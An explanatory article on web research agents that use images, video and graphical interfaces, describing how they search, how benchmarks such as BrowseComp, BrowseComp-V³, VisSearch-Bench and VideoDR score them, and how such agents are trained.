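# Web agents that use images, video and graphical interfaces: how they work, what they have achieved and how they are tested

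## What text-only deep research does and what it misses

A web agent is a language model with tools for using the web. The model chooses an action such as a search, software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. In deep research, an agent searches and reads for many rounds, then writes an answer or a report with its sources. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer deep research products, and there are also open-source versions.

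A text-only agent reads every page as plain text. People also look at photographs, charts and videos, and they use pages through a graphical interface, meaning the buttons, menus, fields and windows on a screen. Some newer agents use pages more as people do. A multimodal model takes images, and sometimes video or sound, as input along with text. A computer-use agent operates a graphical interface, usually by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Some products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, combine these abilities with text reading. All of these agents keep the basic loop of text-only research and add to it.

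### The text-only loop

One question in BrowseComp, a web research test that OpenAI released in April 2025, asks for the name of a short-lived 1990s television series. The cast included an actor born in Tennessee, one who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and one whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than three decades. Searching for all these clues at once is unlikely to help, because few pages, if any, contain them all.

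The simplest agents make a single pass at such a question. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes one, an open-source program called Open Deep Research. A language model writes one search query from the question. The program sends the query to a search engine, opens the top-ranked link and converts the page's visible content to plain text. The model then writes an answer from that text. In the paper's tests, the program answered none of 60 BrowseComp questions correctly, and two commercial systems, one from Anthropic and one from Google, also got none of them right.

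Their own version, ODR+, repeats the loop many times. It starts by extracting the most specific constraints from the question, such as names, dates and places, and writes smaller questions around them, each of which becomes a query. Because the same query returned pages in a different order each time, ODR+ repeats it and keeps the addresses that appear most often. The model reads the full text of those pages and copies only the short passages relevant to the question. The program stores each passage with its address, and the agent later uses these notes for its sources.

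After each round, the model reviews all the notes so far. It proposes an answer to the smaller question if it can, rates its confidence, lists the constraints the answer meets and suggests what to look up next. The loop ends when its confidence rating is high enough or the program reaches a limit on time or rounds. The model then writes a final answer with a justification. ODR+ got only six of the 60 questions right, but when Allabadi and colleagues removed their additions one at a time, they found that each had contributed.

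Later agents leave more of this to the model. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) gives its agent just two tools, one that searches the web and one that fetches a page from its address, and tells the agent to alternate between thinking and using a tool until it can answer. *GISA* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for information-seeking assistants, uses a similar pair. Its search tool returns Google's top ten results. Its browse tool extracts a page's content, which a language model then summarises to remove noise. The agent therefore doesn't see any detail that the extraction or the summary leaves out.

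Runs vary greatly in length. *GISA* allows 30 tool calls per session, while *DR Tulu 2*, a paper on training such agents, reports that one run often needs hundreds of searches. Runs can be this long partly because many searches depend on what the previous one found. Each link in such a chain of evidence is called a hop. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, has 300 verified questions. In 160 of them the agent must follow such a chain, and in the other 140 it must find the one answer that fits several independent clues, as in the television series example.

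A trajectory is the full record of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions during one task. In *WebWeaver* (2025), a system that writes long reports, a planning trajectory is a sequence of thoughts, tool calls and tool responses, interspersed with successive drafts of an outline, that ends when the agent issues a terminate command. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and limits, and it can change results considerably. Steel.dev, which keeps a public leaderboard of agent scores, lists Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% on BrowseComp with a harness that discards the history when it grows too long. The same model scored 69.0% with a simpler method that condenses the history.

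### BrowseComp and its scores

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. According to Allabadi and colleagues, its human writers started with a person, place or thing, then wrote a question that asks for it by a set of properties that together fit nothing else. The answers are short and easy to check. To keep the questions hard, the writers made sure that another person could not answer them within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research both failed.

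The difficulty lies mostly in the search. According to *FALCA* (2026), agents must often reword their queries repeatedly, combine evidence from several pages and rule out candidates that meet only some of the conditions. Small models can answer almost none of these questions from memory. *DeepStress* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, without a search tool. They got between 0 and 2% right on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant that replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents, and 54 to 69% on HotpotQA, an older test built on Wikipedia.

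Scores on the original test have risen quickly. Most of the systems that OpenAI tested at launch scored below 10%.

| Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Best system in OpenAI's launch tests | about 50% | Allabadi and colleagues |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Steel.dev |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | Steel.dev |
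| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents in parallel | 92.2% | Steel.dev |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, one agent | 91.5% | Steel.dev |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 close behind at 90.8%. Two Chinese models have since scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* leaderboard has Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 92.1% in October 2026 and Meituan's LongCat-2.5 at 91.9% in November. Smaller models come fairly close. Steel.dev lists AREX-2, a freely downloadable model with 27 billion parameters, at 84.0%.

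A team of agents scored higher. Anthropic ran ten copies of Claude Opus 5 on each question at once, with tools for messaging one another, and reached 93.6%, which was 3.1 points above its best single agent in the same experiment. The team was also 5.9 times faster than one agent with a budget of ten million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), though it cost more. Anthropic used a pre-release configuration of the model and advises reading the results as a comparison between set-ups, so the exact figure calls for some caution.

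Gaps of a point or two between the leaders probably mean little, because each company runs its own harness and sets its own budget. Kimi K3's score rose from 90.4% to 91.2% when Moonshot changed how the harness handled a long history. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer test in the same style, acknowledges that an agent's apparent skill at searching may partly reflect how much of the web its search index covers. Another problem is that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers and logs online, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes. Anthropic checked its multi-agent runs for leaked answers and counted any it found as wrong.

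Even with these reservations, the best score has risen from about 50% to over 90% in about a year and a half, which is probably more than changes in harnesses alone can explain. Agents can now find obscure facts through long searches, and do so reliably when the facts are in text. BrowseComp has little bearing on whether they can use a web page, and Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page cautions that the benchmark is not primarily a test of controlling pages. LongCat-2.5 scored 91.9% with only a search tool and a browsing tool, over as many as 1,024 rounds, so an agent can apparently come within a point or two of the best score without pressing a button. BrowseComp also grades only the short final answer, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a long report will be complete or that its citations will support its claims.

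### What conversion to text leaves out

Suppose a user asks what share of its water a utility lost to leaks in 2023. The agent finds the right page on the utility's site. In this invented example the page has a heading, a sentence of comment and a bar chart, and the bar for 2023 carries the label "14.2%". The page code, which is the set of instructions from which a browser draws the page, looks like this:

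```html
<h1>Leakage in the Northdale network</h1>
<p>Losses have fallen since we began replacing mains in 2019.</p>
<img src="leakage.png" alt="Bar chart of leakage by year">
<p>Source: company meters.</p>
```

A converter strips out the tags and keeps the words:

```text
Leakage in the Northdale network
Losses have fallen since we began replacing mains in 2019.
[Image: Bar chart of leakage by year]
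Source: company meters.
```

The converted text keeps the subject and the direction of change. It also shows the agent that a chart exists, provided the converter keeps the image's description, which some do not. The figure of 14.2% is lost because it existed only as pixels in leakage.png. No error is raised and the page looks complete to the agent, so it may well move on to a news story with an older or rounded figure, or report only that losses fell.

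Reading the page's accessibility tree instead would not help. Browsers provide this structured list of a page's controls and labels, which screen readers use to read pages aloud for blind people. Many agents use it because it is compact and names every button. For the Northdale page, it would contain a heading, two paragraphs and an image named "Bar chart of leakage by year", but no leakage figures. A text-only agent would have found the answer if the utility had written "14.2% in 2023" in the image's description or put a table under the chart. How much an agent misses on a page therefore depends partly on whether the page's author also gives the information in images as text.

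A multimodal model can look at the chart itself, but it may misread it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on Chartography, a set of questions about specialised charts such as wind roses and candlestick charts. The model scored 29.6% when it could only look at the image and think, and 83.0% when it could also crop the image and run code on it. A labelled bar is much easier to read than a wind rose, but the result suggests that an agent needs tools for examining images as well as the ability to see them.

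Video loses more when converted to text. If the Northdale page also had a recording of a public meeting, the text version might keep only the title and perhaps the running time. A transcript, if there is one, adds what people said but misses anything shown but not spoken, such as a slide that an engineer put up without reading it out. An agent that can process video still has to find the right half-minute in a recording that may last two hours.

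Other content appears only after someone operates the page. Suppose the utility publishes leakage figures for each district, but its site sends them only after a visitor picks a district from a menu. An agent that fetches the page once gets the words "Choose a district" and perhaps the names in the menu. The figures are missing from the page code, the accessibility tree and the plain text because the site has not sent them yet. They are also missing from a screenshot of the page as it first loads, so a multimodal model that only looks at the page can't read them either. To get the figures, an agent has to choose the district and then look again, which is what computer-use agents do. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can do this sort of task, including filling out online forms and updating customer records.

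Scores on text-based tests do not show how often researchers run into these three losses, because the question writers choose which pages matter. *K-BrowseComp*, for example, forbids questions that rely on non-textual sources. Counting the charts, videos and menus on the web would not show how often the losses occur either, since many of the facts they contain also appear in text. A more useful measure would be how often the fact a researcher needs is not available as text.

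*BrowseComp-V³* (2026) provides better evidence on how agents perform when a question does depend on images. It tested people and multimodal models on such questions in early 2026. People answered 68.03% of them correctly, and no model got above 40%. GPT-5.2 was among the best models, and the related GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 77.9% on the original BrowseComp a couple of months earlier. The two tests also differ in ways unrelated to images, so the whole gap can't be attributed to images. Stronger models have been released since.

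## Finding and checking evidence in images

A question about a photograph often concerns something the agent can't yet name, and so can't look up with a text search. Agents that research with images therefore have extra tools alongside text search and a page reader. Image search takes words and returns pictures. Reverse image search takes a picture and returns similar pictures, with links to the pages they appear on. A crop tool cuts out part of a picture and enlarges it.

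*Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent receives a landscape photograph and the question "What is the location?" The agent crops the photograph to a region containing a mountain and runs a reverse image search on the crop. The search returns a candidate name and a clearer photograph. The agent looks up the name with a text search, enlarges part of the clearer photograph to check it, and answers "Zheduo Mountain Pass".

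### From a picture to a checked answer

Most searches are longer than this and can go wrong at any step. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long image searches, describes 17 runs by several models, seven successful and ten failed. The runs were chosen as illustrations, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

The agent first looks over the whole picture for anything that might identify what it shows, such as printed text, a logo or an unusual shape. Sometimes the model recognises the object at once. This saves several searches if it is right, but a wrong identification can misdirect all the later ones. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to identify a motorcycle and then compare other motorcycles from the same official category. Its reverse image search failed with an error. Instead of retrying the search, which would have taken little effort, it treated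 the motorcycle as a Honda Rebel, which is a cruiser. It then looked only at cruisers, found none that met the conditions and reported that there were no matches.

Next the agent decides which part of the picture to search with. The whole picture is a good query if the same photograph is online, since a match leads to a page about it. A picture with several objects usually needs a separate crop for each. In one successful run, GLM-5.3-Flash started with a single image of 12 museum objects, cropped each object, ran a reverse image search on each crop and found their records at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, which listed each object's material and size. A loose crop can return pictures that match the background, while a very tight one may cut off the feature that distinguishes two similar objects. Enlarging a crop helps the model read small labels but can't restore detail missing from the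 file, so an agent that has only a thumbnail needs to find a larger copy.

The agent can then search with the crop itself or with a description of it in words. A reverse image search compares the pictures directly, so the agent doesn't have to identify the object first. Words work better once the agent has a candidate name and needs more pictures of that candidate. But descriptions lose detail, and one such as "metal frame with perforated plates" fits many objects. Wu and colleagues measured a related loss by giving agents written descriptions in place of the images they found. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 22.5% of the tasks with the images, 19.1% with descriptions and 12.3% with only text search and page reading.

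Words in a picture can also lead to the wrong source. GPT-5.5 read "Squaw Canyon" and "Gravel" on a piece of an old map and searched for them. It found a text listing for a 1969 map of Mondovi, Washington, that mentioned a Squaw Canyon and a gravel pit. The agent accepted this as an exact match without seeing the Mondovi map, then spent the rest of the run searching in the wrong place.

After a search, the agent opens the most promising pages. Many page readers return only text, so the agent misses any pictures, as with the Northdale chart. The reader in Wu and colleagues' experiments returns up to 12,000 characters of cleaned text. In one of their tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to classify 30 architectural drawings at the Library of Congress. It found the index of all 30, but when it opened the image files, the reader returned raw binary data that the model could not view. Other harnesses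 avoid this problem. *VGR-Searcher* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a separate tool that loads a chosen image into the model's context, and *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a page reader that can also download images.

The agent then compares the candidate's picture with the original, looking for differences as well as similarities. In one run, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B corrected a mistaken identification this way. The picture showed an instrument with a silver frame and dark perforated plates, which the agent first took for a plate holder from a laboratory machine. It searched for pictures of the plate holder, but they showed blue aluminium, so it dropped that answer and ran a reverse image search. This led to a product page for Pohl's grain cutter, a device for testing barley. A figure caption in a research paper gave the same name.

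The same model failed on another instrument, which it first took for ordinary chemistry glassware. A reverse image search returned the photograph in the question, from a Smithsonian page labelled "Photosynthometer". The agent dismissed it as a similar arrangement and answered with the name of a generic chemistry set. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake with a Leica camera accessory. It found the exact photograph, with a caption identifying the accessory as the OOTGU, but trusted shop listings for a look-alike, the OOBAZ. A page with the original photograph is usually better evidence than several pages with similar ones, though its caption can still be wrong.

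Finally, the agent should check the answer against a source that doesn't depend on the same caption or listing. This only helps if the agent acts on what it finds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, correctly identified a building as Somerset House in London and then had to name the makerspace (a shared workshop) inside it. It chose The Wave, then found that The Wave belonged to an unrelated library. A further search returned the correct name, Makerversity, with an extract from its official site placing it at Somerset House, but the model still gave The Wave as its final answer.

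### Scores on image research

*BrowseComp-V³* measures how well people and agents do this kind of research. A team of more than 20 researchers wrote its 300 questions, which come with 383 images and cover 24 subject areas. They required all the evidence to be findable with public search tools, and checked that strong models could not answer the questions too easily.

The questions are divided into three levels by how the agent must combine visual and textual evidence. The 89 Level 1 questions require it to connect one region of an image with the right text. The 140 Level 2 questions require it to combine several regions, and the 71 Level 3 questions require it to reason across several images.

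For each question, the researchers recorded a search path that leads to the answer and divided it into sub-goals. This lets them give two scores. The success rate is the share of questions with a correct final answer. The process score for a question *q* is the share of its sub-goals that the agent met:

```text
ProcessScore(q) = |Ĝ_q| / |G_q|
```

Here G_q is the set of sub-goals for the question, Ĝ_q is the set that the agent met, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. Suppose a question includes part of a film poster and has four sub-goals: identify the film, find its director, find the poster for the director's next film and count the people on it. An agent that meets all but the last gets a process score of 3/4, or 75%, but the question adds nothing to its success rate.

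The people in the test had PhD-level expertise, an ordinary browser and up to 30 minutes per question. The models date from late 2025. Some ran as web products with their makers' tools, and others ran in OmniSeeker, a harness the researchers built.

| Who answered | Success rate | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| People with a browser | 68.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking, web product | 39.1% | 66.1% |
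| GPT-5.2 in OmniSeeker | 36.0% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, web product | 22.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 without tools | 6.0% | 25.0% |

The process scores show that agents often met many of a question's sub-goals but still failed to answer it correctly. Gemini 3 Pro met nearly as many sub-goals as GPT-5.2-Thinking but answered far fewer questions correctly. GPT-5.2 met a quarter of the sub-goals with no tools at all, so part of each process score probably reflects what the model already knew or could see in the question's images.

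The tasks did not get steadily harder for the models from Level 1 to Level 3. In OmniSeeker, GPT-5.2's process score was 61.8% at Level 1, 55.3% at Level 2 and 57.9% at Level 3, and four of the five models with scores by level did better at Level 3 than at Level 2. In an analysis of four models' failures, the most common cause was misreading an image or picking out the wrong part of it. Closed models such as GPT-5.2 made fewer of these errors, and their main remaining weakness was planning over a long search.

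Some of the failures may come from OmniSeeker. It offers text search, page visits, image search, cropping and reverse image search, with a limit of 20 rounds per question. Image search results and crops enter the conversation as images, but pages come through Jina, an outside service that retrieves and parses their content. If the parsed version is only text, the model can't see an illustration on a page it has opened unless an image search also returns it. That would be a serious handicap, because the test's evidence is often inside web pages. However, GPT-5.2's web product scored only three points higher, so the page reader is unlikely to explain most of the gap with people.

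Newer models have closed that gap. In November 2026, Guo and colleagues tested several of them on the same benchmark, using a harness that can load images from the web.

| Model | Without tools | With search and image tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 26.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20.7% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 14.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.3% | 22.2% |

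Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about six questions out of 300 above the human score, so the two are roughly level. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's models, so the best current score may well be higher.

Better models probably explain only part of the rise. DeepSeek's model averaged 40 turns and 86 tool calls per question, so OmniSeeker's limit of 20 rounds would have cut it short. *BrowseComp-V³* had already found that allowing more rounds raised scores substantially. Scores without tools have also risen, from 6.0% for GPT-5.2 to 26.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The newer models may know more or recognise more of the pictures, but their training data may also include material from the test. Scores still vary widely between models in the same harness, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

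### How these agents learn

Image tools help a model more when it is trained to use them. Huang and colleagues found that a standard set of search and image tools raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal model, from 15.9% to 24.4% across eight benchmarks. Training the model then raised its score to 39.0%. Such training needs many difficult questions with known answers, and examples of an agent solving them.

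WebWatcher, an agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, is an early and influential example. *WebWatcher* (Geng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) started with text questions. For the harder ones, a program began at a Wikipedia page and followed three links from each page to a depth of three, producing a tree of 40 pages. The program picked a path through the tree, and GPT-4o wrote a question that could only be answered by following it. GPT-4o then made the question vaguer, for instance by replacing an exact date with a period.

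To add images, the program replaced the name of something in the question with a phrase such as "the object in the image" and attached a real photograph of it from the web. It discarded a question if the name still appeared in the text or if GPT-4o classified the photograph as irrelevant. About 100,000 questions remained.

GPT-4o then tried to solve questions with the tools WebWatcher would have, which included image search, text search, a page reader and a program for running code. Geng and colleagues kept a trajectory only if it reached the right answer, used at least three tool calls and made sense at every step. Checking the steps removed trajectories in which GPT-4o had guessed the right answer. They trained WebWatcher on 8,000 of the remaining trajectories using supervised fine-tuning. For each step, the model learned to predict GPT-4o's next action from the question, the image and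 everything that had happened so far.

Reinforcement learning followed, on 2,000 further questions. WebWatcher now made its own attempts, 16 per question, and each attempt received a reward:

```text
R = 0.2 × r_f + 0.8 × r_a
```

The format score r_f is 1 if every tool call was valid and 0 otherwise. A language model compares the answer with the correct one and gives it an answer score r_a from 0 to 1. The training method, Group-Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own reward. Suppose all 16 attempts use valid tool calls but only four reach the right answer. Those four receive 1.0 each and the other twelve 0.2, so the average is 0.4. Subtracting it leaves +0.6 for the correct attempts and −0.2 for the wrong ones, and training makes the actions in the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts receive the same reward, every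 difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The larger, 32-billion-parameter version of WebWatcher scored 27.0% on BrowseComp-VL, a test made by the same group. GPT-4o with a simple retrieval step scored 13.4%, and OmniSearch, a search agent built on GPT-4o, scored 16.3%. Geng and colleagues later compared WebWatcher with people on the harder half of the test. People scored 18.0% and took 109 minutes to solve a task, while WebWatcher scored 25.0% and took less than a minute.

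The fine-tuning on GPT-4o's runs was essential. When Geng and colleagues used reinforcement learning without it, scores stayed near zero for many steps because the model kept writing invalid tool calls. With fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning steadily raised scores on LiveVQA, a test about recent images, but scores on BrowseComp-VL and on a hard exam with images rose and fell without a clear trend. Later work shows a similar pattern. The small agent that Guo and colleagues trained improved from 22.2% to 50.0% on *BrowseComp-V³* after learning from example runs, then to 52.0% after reinforcement learning. Its scores varied by about four points between repeated tests, so the last two-point gain could be chance.

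Guo and colleagues point out that WebWatcher's questions also have a weakness, because the agent can do the rest of the search in text once it recognises the object in the photograph. Consistent with this, 62% of WebWatcher's tool calls on BrowseComp-VL were text searches.

Two later projects therefore wrote training questions that require images partway through a search. Yin and colleagues linked Wikipedia articles and pictures in one large network and wrote questions based on paths through both. They did not state in the questions that an image is needed, so the agent has to decide when to look for one. Training on these questions raised their small agent's score on *BrowseComp-V³* by 15.8 points.

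Guo and colleagues instead made the pictures harder to tell apart. A model sees the target picture beside related ones and writes a clue from details, such as a pose or the position of two objects, that rule some of them out. Some questions combine two such clues. In one example, each clue describes an artwork and fits three museums, but only the Detroit Institute of Arts fits both. To test whether the questions made a difference, Guo and colleagues trained the same model separately on equal numbers of example runs from their own questions and from two public collections. It scored 50.0% on *BrowseComp-V³* when trained on their questions and 41.0% with the better of the public collections.

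These methods set the procedure for writing questions before training begins, so many questions may be too easy or too hard for the agent being trained. Huang and colleagues adjust the procedure according to how agents perform, which they call on-policy data evolution. A program picks a picture of a real thing, gathers related web pages and images, organises the evidence and writes a question. After an agent attempts the question, a language model scores the attempt on qualities such as difficulty and the need for visual evidence, and works out which stage of question-writing caused any problem. The program then changes the settings for that stage and starts another round.

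In one round, the program started from a United Nations map and produced a question about trust territories, which were under UN supervision. The agent had to count the trust territories on a map from September 1948 and compare that number with the original total. The correct answer was 10 out of 11, or 91%. The agent failed, partly because it mistook South-West Africa for a trust territory. According to the analysis, the question was hard but answerable, and the failure was due to limited visual evidence and low-resolution copies of the map. Among other changes, the program increased its number of steps for examining images and lowered the share of sources with pictures from 50% to 40%.

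The next question used a nautical chart of Baltimore harbour. The agent had to read the name of a shipping terminal, find the contract for dredging nearby and work out the cost per cubic yard. It kept zooming and searching with the chart but never found the contract. The analysis rated this question too hard and again found too little visual evidence, so the program returned the share of sources with pictures to 50%.

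The method adapts less than its name suggests. Huang and colleagues run it for up to five rounds of 32 questions each, then freeze the settings and generate the full training set, so the questions don't keep changing as the agent improves. For supervised fine-tuning, the attempts come from a teacher model, GPT-5.2, so only the questions for reinforcement learning reflect the failures of the agent being trained.

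Even so, the feedback seems to help. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning worked better with 4,000 questions from the adjusted recipe than with 4,000 from the original. Over both stages of training, the 8-billion-parameter agent's average score rose from 24.9% to 39.0%, and a 30-billion-parameter agent's rose from 30.6% to 41.5%. As with the other agents, most of the gain came from learning from example runs.

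### Keeping track of many images

An agent that can identify one object may still lose track in a task that involves thirty. VisSearch-Bench tests this with 204 human-written tasks that require an agent to connect what it sees in many images with facts from the web. A typical reference solution has about 17 steps, and the longest has 61. An answer counts as correct only if it contains everything the question asks for and nothing else.

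| Type of task | Number of tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Check every member of a set | 68 | 11.8% |
| Follow a chain of visual clues | 34 | 32.4% |
| Combine a chain with checks on a set | 34 | 23.5% |
| Tell apart objects that look alike | 34 | 44.1% |
| Follow the order or layout of a picture | 34 | 50.0% |

Kimi K3 had the best overall score, 26.5%, using a simple harness that alternates between reasoning and using a tool. GPT-5.5 scored 25.5%. Without tools, no model scored above 6.4%.

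Tasks about whole sets are hard because small errors add up. If an agent classifies each object correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will classify a set of 12 objects without error in only 28% of attempts, and a set of 30 in about 4%. Similarly, GPT-5.5 had a process score of 44.1% on these tasks, which gives credit for correct parts of an answer, but completed only 8.8% of them.

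The harness's limits also make these tasks harder. Wu and colleagues allow 60 tool calls and 20 images per task, counting the images in the question and every crop. An agent therefore can't look at each of the 30 architectural drawings separately. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the image limit on that task and classified only two drawings. The limits may partly explain why that model scored 22.5% here, while a version of it scored 63.3% on *BrowseComp-V³*, where it averaged 86 tool calls per question.

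Other failures came from agents losing their place in the search. One task gave Qwen3.8-27B a map of a shuttle route in Yosemite and asked it to check the facilities at each stop in order. The agent went from stop 2 to stop 14 and missed stop 12, which lay between them on the route. In another task, a picture linked a series of animation files to the people who had uploaded them, and each person's column gave the number of the next file. GPT-5.5 attached the title and uploader of file 3720 to file 5231, so its search was wrong from the first step. Kimi K3 solved the task by opening the record for each file and returning to the picture before choosing the next one.

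Looking at more images doesn't always help, perhaps because each one adds information the model has to organise. When Wu and colleagues replaced the images that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found with written descriptions, the model lost 20 correct answers but gained 13 on tasks it had failed with the images. General descriptions leave out details that matter for some comparisons, but they may be easier to organise.

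Huang and colleagues' harness numbers every image, including crops and search results, so that any later tool can take it as input. An agent can therefore crop a photograph it found many steps earlier, or search with it. They tested this on MM-BrowseComp, a set of 224 difficult questions with images. Their trained 8-billion-parameter agent answered 12.5% correctly with numbering, and 7.6% when it could still see the images but not pass them to later tools. The difference is 11 questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but the score also rose steadily as they let the agent reuse images from further back. The agent still has to keep its own record of which objects it has checked and what it concluded about them.

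## Finding evidence in video

Evidence in a video may appear for only a few seconds or be spread across scenes many minutes apart, whereas a photograph shows all its evidence at once. The sound and the picture can also carry different facts. For example, the leakage figure might appear on the slide that the Northdale engineer didn't read out, while she explained the causes only in speech.

In *Video-Browser* (2025, revised October 2026), Liang, Shu and colleagues tested how much a video-searching agent relied on transcripts and on video frames. The agent answered 27.3% of questions correctly with both, 19.8% without transcripts and 9.8% without frames. Every question required something visible in a video, so removing the frames was bound to hurt more, but the transcripts still helped considerably.

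In some tasks, the user supplies the video, and the agent searches it and the web. In others, the agent must first find the video, which is often the harder part.

### From a question to the right moment

Video search engines mostly match a query against titles, descriptions and tags, which may share few words with a question about something visible in the video. Liang, Shu and colleagues built Video-BrowseComp, a test with 660 human-written questions, to measure this problem. For 450 of them, the agent searches a fixed collection of about 12,000 videos, so the results don't change from day to day. A standard keyword search using the unaltered question as the query put the right video in its top ten for only 7.2% of questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the query, this rose to 29.9%. A search method that compares meanings rather than exact words reached 48.5% even with unaltered questions,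 but an agent can't choose how a video site's search works.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly when it received the right video, and 39.8% when it had to search for the video. Its searches returned the right video for only 43.6% of questions, so most of the drop in accuracy probably occurred before it examined any video closely.

A search may return several plausible videos, and opening each one takes time. *VideoResearchAgent* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successful search of live video services took 13 seconds on average, and opening a new video took 41 seconds. Eight of 30 searches and two of ten attempts to open a video failed. To save time, Liang, Shu and colleagues' agent, Video-Browser, previews each candidate as 18 small frames arranged in two grids. When the right video was among the top ten results, a small model picked it out 75.3% of the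 time with these previews, compared with 57.4% from titles and other text alone.

Next the agent reads the transcript, if there is one. Timestamps let it jump to the minute when the engineer starts talking about leaks. The agent then samples frames around that point, or across the whole video if the speech doesn't help, and narrows the search to the few seconds that show the evidence.

The agent extracts a clue from those seconds to use in a web search. The clue may be a name on a sign, or a frame that the agent crops for a reverse image search. In *Thinking Beyond Videos*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which their agent, VideoRover, had to trace the ancestry of a Roman family associated with a coin. VideoRover found a close-up of the coin in the video, but several text searches failed to identify the family. It then searched with the frame and opened one of the resulting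 pages, which led it to the answer, a son of the legendary king Numa Pompilius.

The agent can also return to the video after learning something from the web. For instance, it might read that two similar coins differ by one letter, and then need to look at the close-up again to tell which coin the video shows.

Weak agents often get stuck before they reach this stage. Zhou and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, up to 50 turns for each of the 210 Video-BrowseComp questions that use the live web. It ran out of turns on 60% of them, and in half of those runs it was repeating the same calls. After an uninformative search, it repeated the exact query 35% of the time.

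They then trained the model on example runs and on practice with a local copy of a video search service. During practice, the program shuffled results, added misleading ones and sometimes removed the right video, so the model couldn't just rely on the top result. The trained model ran out of turns on only 2.9% of questions, and its score rose from 30.0% to 40.5%.

### How many frames to look at

One hour of video sampled at one frame per second gives 3,600 frames. The number of tokens per frame depends on the model and the resolution. At 250 tokens per frame, for example, the full hour would take 900,000 tokens before the agent had searched for anything.

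Most agents look at far fewer frames. Suppose the Northdale recording lasts an hour and the slide with the leakage figure stays on screen for five seconds. If the frames are evenly spaced and the slide could appear at any time, the chance that at least one frame shows it is:

```text
chance = time on screen / gap between frames   (at most 100%)
```

| First look at the video | Frames | Gap | Chance of seeing the slide |
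|---|---|---|---|
| One frame per second | 3,600 | 1 second | 100% |
| VideoRover's limit in training | 256 | 14 seconds | 36% |
| VideoRover's limit in tests | 64 | 56 seconds | 9% |
| Video-Browser's preview | 18 | 200 seconds | 2.5% |

VideoRover's first pass shrinks each frame to at most 224 × 224 pixels. At that resolution, the model might detect a slide but be unable to read the number on it.

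VideoRover makes up for this with a second tool, which returns a chosen part of the video at two frames per second and its original resolution, up to a limit of 32 frames, or 16 seconds. A first look of 64 frames and three such clips add up to 160 frames, less than 5% of the 3,600. The saving in tokens is smaller, because sharper frames usually need more tokens. The agent also has to choose the right 48 seconds, and a first look with gaps of nearly a minute may give it little guidance. A transcript or a clue from the web can help it choose.

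Repeated viewing seems to help. When Liu, Ma and colleagues removed the clip tool, VideoRover's average score fell from 57.7% to 49.6%. But VideoRover was trained with the tool, and a model trained without it might have scored higher than 49.6%. Removing the tool prevented the first close look as well as any later ones, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from returning to the video after a web search.

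Even a full pass through a video at one frame per second would miss a half-second gesture about half the time. In *VideoSearcher*, Gao, Bao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their agent, which works at this rate, may miss brief movements. They also did not focus on questions that depend on sound.

### The VideoDR benchmark

VideoDR tests research that starts from a supplied video. For *Watching, Reasoning and Searching*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recruited three annotators to write the questions. The May 2026 version has 500 questions, each requiring clues from several frames and at least one search for further facts. The annotators discarded any question they could answer from the video alone or the web alone.

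In one example, the agent has to recognise a museum from clues in the video. It must then look up the museum's "don't miss" exhibits, work out which is closest to the entrance and give that exhibit's accession number, WB.67.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested six models in two ways. In the fixed workflow, a model watches the video once and writes down the relevant clues. The system then uses these notes to search the web, without seeing the video again. The free agent receives the video and the question together and decides when and what to search. It can't re-watch the video either once the research has started, so VideoDR does not test whether agents can return to the video as described above. Five people also tried each question, with the video and a browser.

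| Who answered | Fixed workflow | Free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.6% | 33.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.8% | 21.8% |
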